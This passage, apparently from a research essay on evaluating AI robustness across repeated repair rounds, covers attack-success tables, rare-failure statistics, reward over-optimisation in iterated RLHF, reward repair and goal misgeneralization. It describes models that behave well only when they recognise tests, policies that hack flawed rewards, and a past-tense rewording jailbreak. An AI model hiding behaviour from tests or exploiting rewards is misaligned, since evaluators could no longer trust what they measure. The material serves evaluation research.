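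Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err, have long made this mistake. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recount that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, broke more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues. Often a standard attack that already existed when the defence was published was enough. Many of these defences had stopped the attack algorithm from working without making the model robust. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the error most. If a defence transforms each image at random, the gradient differs on every attempt, and the attack fails to find an image that fools the model. Such images still exist, and an attacker can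 find them by averaging the gradient over many random transformations. According to Schwinn and colleagues, this and a few similar techniques broke most of the defences.

They expected fewer such corrections for language models, because attacks on them require more resources and work less reliably, so few outsiders would have the means or the incentive to repeat an evaluation. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 language-model defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

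### The cross-round table

A better record includes every version of the model and every set of attacks. Attackers search the original model, M₀, for failures, and the attacks that work form the set A₀. The developers use A₀ to repair the model, which gives M₁. Attackers then search M₁ and produce A₁, which leads to M₂, and so on. At the end, the developers run every attack set against every model and record the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack set. The entry S(*i*, *j*) is the success rate of attack set A*ⱼ* against model M*ᵢ*.

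Each column gives one attack set's success rate against successive versions of the model. S(1, 1) is the success rate of A₁ against the model it was made for, and S(2, 1) shows whether the repair stopped it. If the rate rises again further down the column, a later repair has undone an earlier one. S(0, 1), the cell above S(1, 1), is the success rate of A₁ against the original model and shows whether the weakness was already there. If it wasn't, the first repair probably introduced it.

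The table also needs a column for fresh attackers. For each model, a new attacker starts separately with a fixed budget, and the developers never use its attacks in a repair. The attacks in A₁ and A₂ were also new when found, but they came from an attacker that had been through the earlier rounds and might have settled into one style. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) compiled a full table for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and also trained separate attackers against the final version.

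The following four tables are illustrations with invented numbers. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeed.

Illustration 1: convergence

| Model | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| M₁ | 5 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| M₂ | 2 | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| M₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Illustration 2: plateau

| Model | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
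| M₁ | 5 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| M₂ | 2 | 4 | 40 | 42 |
| M₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |

Illustration 3: cycling

| Model | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 80 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| M₁ | 5 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| M₂ | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| M₃ | 80 | 5 | 5 | 80 |

Illustration 4: concealment

| Model | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Fresh | Fresh, outside a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
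| M₁ | 5 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 79 |
| M₂ | 2 | 4 | 20 | 22 | 81 |
| M₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 80 |

The final models in the convergence and plateau tables do equally well against every old attack, but fresh attackers succeed 5% of the time against the convergence model and 40% of the time against the plateau model.

In the cycling table, every repair stops the attack that prompted it, but the first attack, A₀, works again on M₃. The fresh column stays at 80% throughout, which on its own would look like a plateau with no progress. The upper cells also differ from those in the convergence table. Here A₂ succeeds only 5% of the time against M₀ and M₁, so the second repair introduced the weakness that A₂ exploits, whereas in the convergence table A₂ would have worked on the original model 60% of the time.

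The first four columns of figures are the same under concealment as under convergence. The last column of the concealment table gives the success rate of the same fresh attackers when the model cannot tell it is being tested. Developers cannot fill in that column by running more of the usual tests, because a model that recognises tests will behave well in those too.

Real tables are noisier. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 11%, so a fall from 10% to 5% could easily be due to chance. The same judge must also decide what counts as a success in every cell. Schwinn and colleagues point out that language models used as judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and that a company may change a proprietary judge between evaluations.

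### Progress when both sides change

Researchers who evolve competing programs ran into the same measurement problem in the 1990s. In competitive coevolution, two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, adapt to each other, and each individual's score depends on its current opponents. A steady score may mean that both sides are improving or that neither is. The same ambiguity arises if attacks succeed half the time against each round's model in a repair cycle.

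In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed comparing the best individual of each generation with the best opponents of its own and every earlier generation. The results form a triangular version of the cross-round table. Continual progress should appear as smooth shading, and regular cycling as diagonal bands.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 such plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. None had regular bands. To find out what could produce the patchwork, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors. Players that consisted of one probability for each move cycled regularly and produced bands. Players that could react to an opponent's previous moves cycled irregularly and produced a patchwork. But two populations that drifted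 at random, without selection, also produced a patchwork.

To tell irregular cycling from drift, they had to record which moves the best players favoured. With selection, whenever the best player in one population came to favour Rock, the other population's best player came to favour Paper. Drift produced no repeating sequence. A team that repairs AI models could similarly record which kinds of exploit work in each round and check whether they return in the same order.

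Win totals can also mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498. The first has more wins even if the second beats it head to head. The paper's alternative is a dominance tournament, in which a new champion counts as an advance only if it beats every earlier dominant strategy. This needs far fewer contests than a full table, but Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, object that it also discards a lot of information. They instead sampled about every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of contests a hundredfold while preserving long-term trends. Most repair cycles have few enough rounds for a full table.

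Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against old ones as well, and global progress extends to new ones. They report that earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress. Most often, populations kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

Progress against past opponents (historical progress) does not guarantee progress against opponents in general (global progress). Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with evolving predators and prey. In one run, individuals faced only the current opposing champion. In another, they also faced earlier champions, which made them more reliable against their own past opponents, but in some circumstances they still lost to individuals from the first run. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend testing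 individuals against opponents from separate runs. This is also a reason to give fresh attackers in a repair cycle different starting points and methods, since an attacker trained on the cycle's old attacks may miss the same weaknesses its predecessors missed.

Game theory offers a measure that does not depend on which opponents happen to exist. A model's exploitability is the gap between its worst case and the best worst case that anyone could achieve:

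E(*m*) = max over *a* of *L*(*m*, *a*) − *v*.

Here *L*(*m*, *a*) is the harm that attack *a* does to model *m*, as before, and *v* is the smallest worst-case harm that any model or random mixture of models allows. In the earlier example with three attacks and three repaired versions, each version on its own has a worst-case attack success rate of 1, and the best mixture has a worst-case rate of 1/3, so each version's exploitability is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

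Nobody can try every attack on a large model. As Tseng and colleagues explain, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the worst case is at least 5%, but a better attacker might succeed every time.

A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has tested the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues note that evaluators in image research could check that larger attack budgets gave the attacker better results and that an attacker with no limits always won. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different one, so a failure to fool the model would point to a faulty evaluation. This check does not carry over directly to language models, because even unrestricted attacks often fail without a lot of manual work.

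As a substitute, Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The evaluators then know that a successful attack exists, so an attacker who fails to find it is too weak. Schwinn and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that simplified targets can miss real weaknesses. For example, people discovered that rewording a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, a trick that automated attacks had not found. An attacker who finds the planted trigger may still overlook other failures like this.

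### Forgetting, attack cost, transfer and usefulness

A single number for the return of old weaknesses makes long tables easier to monitor. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, a study of language-model safety training, define a forgetting statistic:

F(*t*₀, *t*) = average over *x* in H(*t*₀) of [ASR*ₜ*(*x*) − ASR*ₜ₀*(*x*)].

H(*t*₀) is the set of attacks that succeeded in round *t*₀, and ASR*ₜ*(*x*) is the success rate of attack *x* against the model from round *t*. A positive value means the later model is more vulnerable to these attacks than the model they were made for.

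To detect a repair that has stopped working, developers should measure forgetting from the first model after the repair. In the cycling table, A₀ succeeds 80% of the time against both M₀ and M₃, so F(0, 3) is zero and would not count as forgetting. But A₀ succeeds only 5% of the time against M₁, the first model after the repair, so measuring from there gives S(3, 0) − S(1, 0) = 75 percentage points.

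Luck can also distort the comparison. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If an attack works on 30% of attempts, a tester may try it once, see it work and add it to the file. It will then fail on about 70% of later attempts even if nobody repairs anything. Developers therefore need to run each attack many times both before and after the repair.

Developers can detect progress that success rates miss by measuring how much effort an attack takes. For a model *m* and a target success rate *q*, let C(*m*, *q*) be the smallest amount of computing power, queries to the model or hours of human work with which an attacker reaches that rate. Tseng and colleagues use a version of this measure when they compare the computing power needed to train an attacker that beats a Go program with the computing power used to train the program. If an attacker runs out of resources before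 reaching *q*, the developers know only that C(*m*, *q*) is higher than the amount used, and they should not record the attack as impossible.

Increasing the number of attempts an attack needs protects against some attackers more than others. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Cutting *p* from 10% to 1% raises this average from 10 attempts to 100. That may deter someone typing prompts by hand, but a program can easily make 100 attempts.

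To measure transfer, developers can exclude a whole family of attacks from the repairs, such as everything that relies on role-play. Excluding individual prompts is not enough, because close variants of them may remain in the training data. Let R be the proportion by which a repair cuts a family's success rate:

R = 1 − (success rate after) / (success rate before).

Transfer is R for the excluded family divided by R for the families used in the repair. Suppose both started at 60%, and the repair reduced the families it used to 3% and the excluded family to 45%. R is then 0.95 for the families used and 0.25 for the excluded one. Transfer is about 0.26, so the repair was about a quarter as effective on the excluded family as on the others.

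None of these measures would penalise a model that refused every request, so developers also need to measure the loss of usefulness, U(M₀) − U(M*ₜ*), where U is a score on ordinary work. Yu and colleagues check how often their models still answer harmless requests and how well they do on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Developers need both checks because a model can keep its scores on general tests while refusing more harmless questions.

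### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A model that passes every test may still fail many times in use. Suppose developers run 3,000 independent tests, sampled from the same distribution as users' requests, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*.

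The expected number of failures in use is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. At a rate of 0.1%, ten million uses would mean about 10,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but 3,000 tests without a failure do not rule out 10,000. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure. The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. The same paper compares a strict definition that covers only harmful answers with broader definitions that first add any failure to refuse, and then gibberish as well.

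These bounds assume that the tests are independent, which they often are not. In one experiment, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If the correlation between failures on paraphrases of the same query were 0.5, a set like this would be equivalent to about 594 independent tests (7,725/(1 + 24 × 0.5)). With no failures, the upper bound would be about 0.5%, instead of 0.04% for 7,725 independent tests.

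*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) emphasises that an evaluation can miss failures even when its queries resemble those in deployment, because users make many times more of them. The paper measures a continuous risk for each query and forecasts how the highest risks grow with the number of queries. A pass-or-fail test would treat a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer the same as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, since both would almost always pass.

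*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for this. Let Q be the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, and let τ be the highest acceptable value of Q. The probability that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is

1 − P(Q ≤ τ)^*n*.

If one query in a million exceeds the threshold, ten million queries will almost certainly include at least one that does. Developers can estimate P(Q ≤ τ) from an evaluation set, and in the paper's experiment the estimate reliably predicted the risk on unseen queries.

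The individual risks are hard to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which sampling answers directly would take too long. One remedy is to split a rare event into stages. If an answer must pass through three stages before it becomes harmful, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance given the one before, the overall probability is one in a million. Estimating each stage separately takes thousands of samples instead of millions, but it requires a score that accurately tracks which answers are getting closer to harm.

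A different question is how many failures belong to kinds that nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If *f*₁ kinds of failure have appeared once in *n* tests, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

*f*₁/*n*.

Suppose 3,000 tests reveal 12 kinds of failure, six of them only once. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. Over ten million similar uses, about 20,000 would involve kinds of failure that the tests missed. If every kind has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but other kinds may still exist.

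The method assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution, and adversarial search violates this. An attacker who finds a new exploit usually tries variations on it, so a kind of failure that has appeared once soon appears fifty times. If this happens to all six kinds in the example, the estimate falls to zero even though testers have learned nothing about the kinds not yet found. An attacker rewarded for novelty avoids repeating itself, which inflates the number of kinds seen once and raises the estimate. Repairs also change the distribution. The estimate depends, too, on how finely testers group failures, such as whether they count "wrong dose of insulin" separately from "wrong dose". Good-Turing is therefore suited to a random sample of ordinary use and should not be applied to a collection of attacks.

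### A minimum protocol

A claim that repeated repair has made a model more robust needs at least the following evidence.

- **A fixed attack budget.** Developers set the computing power, queries and human hours before each round and keep them the same for every model. They also run the same kind of attacker on the original model, where it should succeed. Otherwise a low success rate on the repaired model may only reflect a weak attacker.
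- **Fresh attackers.** These know how the latest repair works, start separately from the cycle's own attackers and include methods that no repair has used. Their attacks stay out of training. If developers do use one in a repair, it becomes an old attack and they need a new attacker.
- **Retained old attacks.** Every attack set goes back into the table each round, with enough repeated attempts to distinguish a returning weakness from chance.
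- **Several seeds.** Training depends partly on random choices, so developers repeat both the repair cycle and the fresh attacks with different random starting points. If each attacker has an independent 30% chance of finding a serious weakness, a single attacker misses it 70% of the time and five attackers all miss it about 17% of the time. The report should include the most successful attacker as well as the average, because a real attacker needs only one method that works.
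- **A held-out measure of the intended objective.** For the medical model, doctors could judge a sample of answers without using the rubric. Their judgements must not influence the reward, the training data, the choice of model or the decision to stop. The sample should include ordinary harmless questions, so that the doctors also notice if the model has become safer only by refusing to help.

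## Experiments where the intended objective is known

In a simulation, experimenters can choose the intended objective themselves by specifying a true reward. They give the training process only as much information about that reward as human feedback would reveal, then use the full reward to score the model after each repair. The developers of the medical model can't do this because nobody can write down good medical advice as a formula, so they need doctors to tell them whether a repair has helped.

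Researchers have studied both kinds of fault in this way. Some start with a flawed reward and repair it over several rounds. Others start with a correct reward and a model that has learned the wrong goal anyway, and change the situations it trains in.

### Retraining the reward model on new answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model (the policy) is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the policy's answers differ more and more from the ones people compared, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Eventually the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Developers often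 respond by collecting comparisons of the new answers and retraining both models, a repair cycle in which the policy also serves as the attacker.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle with a simulated judge. The judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which replaced the human raters and defined the true score. The reward models under repair had only 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the policy had 410 million. Each round had three steps:

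1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on the judge's choices.
3. The policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

The reward model learns a score *R* for each answer such that the judge prefers answer *y*₀ to answer *y*₁ with probability

1/(1 + exp(*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₀))).

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. In the third step, the policy's reward is *R* minus a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy. The average of this logarithm, the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the policy.

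The cycle worked best when each reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far and the policy restarted from its original version each round. With this setup, the reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's each round, and the policy's true score rose. The difference was clearest under heavy optimisation, where the first-round policy's true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth-round policy's stayed positive. However, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

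Four rounds are too few to tell whether the cycle had reached a plateau or was still converging slowly. Wolf and colleagues explain that the convergence theorem for performative prediction does not answer this question, because it assumes that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. That assumption generally fails here, since a slightly different reward model can produce a policy that gives very different answers.

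Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because the policy trains towards them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of scores. They rescaled the reward model's scores and the judge's scores to have the same mean and variance and then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*s*, *s*′)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *s*)].

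Here *r* and *r*′ are drawn from the reward model's scores, *s* and *s*′ are drawn from the judge's scores, and *k* is close to 1 for similar numbers and close to 0 for very different ones. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round.

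A reward model can have a low discrepancy and still be wrong. If the judge scores three answers −1, 0 and 1 and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, the two sets of scores have the same distribution, but the reward model ranks the answers in reverse order. The results also suggest some caution about relying on discrepancy, because reward models trained on only the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy in the final round, but pooling all the comparisons produced policies with higher true scores.

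### What should carry over between rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the comparisons for each new reward model. Pooling all rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a constant-size sample from all rounds, still did much better than stopping after one round. The result for the constant-size sample shows that comparisons of newer answers help even when the amount of data stays the same. But the pooled set had grown to about 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and part of its advantage probably came from its size. Training only once, on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, would show how much the repetition itself contributes.

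Combining old reward models worked less well than keeping old data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models' scores or parameters did about as well as using only the newest reward model. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Where the policy started each round mattered more than how the reward models were combined. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting the policy from its original version with continuing from the previous round's version, using the same kind of sampled data. Policies that restarted improved every round. Those that continued over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their answers had become less varied, so further training had little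 to select from. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs with the worst over-optimisation still did not recover.

A better reward may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse reward. Developers who keep training the same model could wrongly conclude that the new reward is flawed. Restarting from a version that hasn't learned the exploit avoids this, but it also discards anything useful the policy has learned since.

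The true scores came from 2,000 new instructions in the same dataset. They show how well each reward model held up when a policy was trained against it, but they are only weak evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar kinds of requests.

### Correcting a flawed reward

Wolf and colleagues' reward models learned what the judge wanted entirely from comparisons. Developers who have written a reward by hand may prefer to keep the parts that work. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), leaves the original reward in place and learns a correction to add to it:

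*r*ₜ₊₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*₀(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *g*ₜ(*s*, *a*, *s*′).

Here *r*₀ is the developers' reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s*′, and *g*ₜ is the correction after *t* rounds. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its runs with those of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. PBRR then learns a new correction from all the comparisons so far.

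When the judge prefers a run that the reward ranked lower, the correction can either raise the reward for the better run or lower it for the worse one. PBRR favours lowering it, because hand-written rewards often go wrong by paying too much for something. Its loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*ₚ + λ₁*L*₊ + λ₂*L*₋.

- *L*ₚ is the usual preference loss, which is small when the corrected reward predicts the judge's choices well.
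- *L*₊ penalises any correction to runs in pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. It is the average of *g*(τ₁)² + *g*(τ₂)² over those pairs, where *g*(τ) is the total correction along run τ.
- *L*₋ is the average of *g*(τ)² for the preferred run in each pair that the original reward ranked wrongly. It discourages raising the better run's reward, so lowering the worse run's reward becomes the cheaper fix.

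The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as comparisons accumulate, so enough evidence can override both penalties.

One test task shows what the penalties do. A robot should water every tomato in a small grid, but the flawed reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes. With the preference loss alone, training raised the reward for the reference policy's moves, and the new policy copied them without exploring the rest of the grid. With the two penalties added, the repair mostly lowered the reward for bad behaviour, so the original reward for watering the other tomatoes remained.

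### What the theorem guarantees

In symbols, PBRR's guarantee for a policy π that a repair leaves unchanged is

*J*(π) ≥ *J*(π_ref),

where *J* is a policy's expected true reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The proof needs all of the following:

- Training always finds the best policy for the current reward.
- The judge makes no mistakes and always prefers the run with less regret, meaning the run whose actions gave up less true reward compared with the best possible play. PBRR also assumes this when it fits the correction.
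- There are finitely many possible runs, and the judge compares every run of the current policy with every run of the reference policy.
- The corrected reward agrees with every comparison made so far.
- The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink towards zero.
- The comparisons involve only the current policy and the reference policy, without any further exploration.
- All runs start in the same state. This one is harmless, since an artificial first state can lead to all the real ones.

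If a repair leaves the policy unchanged, the judge has already compared that policy's runs with the reference policy's. The policy is the best one for the corrected reward, so that reward ranks the policy's runs at least as high as the reference policy's. The corrected reward matches the judge's verdicts on all these comparisons, so the policy's runs are also at least as good by the true reward.

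This may still be far from good. The following example resembles one in the paper, but its numbers are invented. The policy chooses among four options, and the reference policy always chooses C.

| Option | Flawed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C (reference) | 5 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 10 |

The policy first chooses A. The judge prefers C, so the correction lowers A's reward below 5. The policy then chooses B, which the judge prefers to C. The flawed reward already ranked B above C, so PBRR changes nothing and the cycle stops. The policy earns a true reward of 4 and never tries D, which would earn 10. If B had been the best option, one comparison would have been enough to find it. The paper proves that in such a case, comparing random pairs among *n* options would take *n*/2 comparisons on average.

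The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. In the experiments, PBRR did about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, but the theorem would then guarantee only a policy no worse than a random one.

The experiments did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions either. The simulated judge compared runs by total reward instead of regret and sometimes ranked the worse run higher, and the training algorithm could fail to find the best policy. The good results below are therefore evidence about how the method performs in practice, but they do not demonstrate the theorem.

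A stronger theorem covers a version of PBRR that explores more. When the data leave too much uncertainty about other policies, this version compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. The total shortfall of the policies it compares grows roughly in proportion to √*T* over *T* rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends towards zero. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The version's calculations are impractical for complex tasks, and the paper tested it only in random worlds with six states.

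### Four tasks with flawed rewards

The main experiments used four tasks in which policies were known to exploit the reward.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the policy did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
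| Motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the slip road with self-driving cars so that nobody could join the motorway | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Paid for tomatoes that only looked watered | Went to the sprinkler and stayed there | 361 |

PBRR produced a better policy than the reference policy in all four tasks. Over nine runs of each method, it beat every rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of every task except traffic. No rival significantly beat it in any task after the comparisons began.

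Several competing methods, including ordinary RLHF, improved and then got worse as they received more comparisons. RLHF learned the reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, it had correctly learned that visiting more tomatoes was better, but its learned reward counted every entry into a tomato's square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit. The robot therefore stayed with a single tomato and collected the learned reward repeatedly. RLHF's performance recovered in later rounds and then fell again. The paper's explanation is that small changes in a reward can cause large changes in the policy, which is also why Wolf and colleagues could not rely on the convergence theorem.

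The true scores do not show whether these swings are cycling, with old faults returning, or whether new faults took their place. Either way, the swings are a practical problem, because a developer who cannot see the true score would not know whether the latest round was a good one.

Another competing method started from the flawed reward, as PBRR does, but compared only runs of its own policy. In the tomato task, that policy passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The judge preferred runs that watered more of these three, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid. The policy never went to the tomatoes in the top half, so no comparison could show that they were worth visiting. The repairs plateaued because the policy stopped producing useful tests.

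A repaired reward may also fail under more optimisation than the repair process used. The paper trained new policies from scratch on the rewards that PBRR had repaired, for longer than before. The policies did as well as before in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task. In the diabetes task they did well at first, but their true performance declined after much longer training. Longer training is a stronger stress test, and here it probably exposed faults that the shorter training had missed. The paper suggests training for no longer than the repair process did, which avoids the failure without removing its cause.

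The quality of the comparisons and of the original reward also matters. In the tomato task, PBRR coped with a slight increase in the judge's error rate. It did worse with twice the noise, when the judge's accuracy on pairs it had ranked correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%. It also fell short of near-optimal performance when the original reward was a random neural network, which had nothing worth keeping.

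### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

None of this would help the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Adding a few varied levels to the training was a very effective repair. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably in new levels, and more variation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to reach coins in any position.

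Experimenters need a baseline to measure whether an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent that runs right will often hit it by accident. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), used a simple program that moved or jumped to the right at random. The program got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and even that difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a success rate of about 59% could look like evidence that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

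Wrong goals can be harder to correct than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

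These repairs worked because the experimenters knew that the agents were relying on position. The shortcut was less obvious in a third experiment, where an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training levels had never separated colour from shape, and a developer would have to notice this before adding levels that did.

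### Letting an adversary choose the levels

An automated search might find the right levels without anyone knowing the shortcut. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested adversaries that look for levels on which the agent has high regret:

*G*(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ).

*V*(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π on level θ, so regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible on that level. An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret could keep choosing mazes where a wall cuts off the cheese. Every agent scores zero on those mazes, so regret is also zero and the agent has nothing to learn. Regret is high when the mouse runs past cheese it could have reached.

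Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so a wrong goal can survive if the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that expose the wrong goal is no larger than the training error ε.

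They also prove that minimising the highest regret avoids the problem, because a level's regret counts in full however rare the level is. If the agent can see the whole level, a perfect agent would have zero regret everywhere, so an agent within ε of the optimum loses at most ε on any mix of the same levels. The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. It also covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so it doesn't cover the medical objective that changes in 2035.

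Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key could open a chest. The levels that exposed the wrong goal had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys themselves would waste time collecting ones it couldn't use.

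The share of exposing levels in the training mix ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as controls. The experiment compared three ways of choosing levels from it:

- random sampling, the standard method;
- replay, which keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on those;
- replay with editing, which also makes random changes to the stored levels and keeps the results with the highest regret.

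Random sampling produced the wrong goal unless exposing levels made up at least about 10% of the mix in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method trained agents to seek the cheese when the share was 1%, and some succeeded with even less. The best method, which combined editing with an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Langosco and colleagues' 2% in CoinRun is consistent with the 10% that random sampling needed here, because the share needed can vary between games.

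The search still failed in some conditions. At 0%, replay had no exposing levels to find, and editing could not create any because the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into an exposing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, the method could prevent the wrong goal even at 0%. An adversary's success therefore depends heavily on which changes its designers allow.

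Estimating regret was harder. The exact calculation needs the best possible score on each level, which the experimenters found with a maze-solving algorithm. In most real tasks nobody knows that score, so the practical substitute is the agent's best score so far on that level. In the key game, agents rarely achieved a high score by chance on the exposing levels, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low and the adversary overlooked them. Editing with this estimate did worse than random sampling. The unvisited tomatoes posed a similar difficulty, because an agent's record can't show what it is missing if it has never done the right thing.

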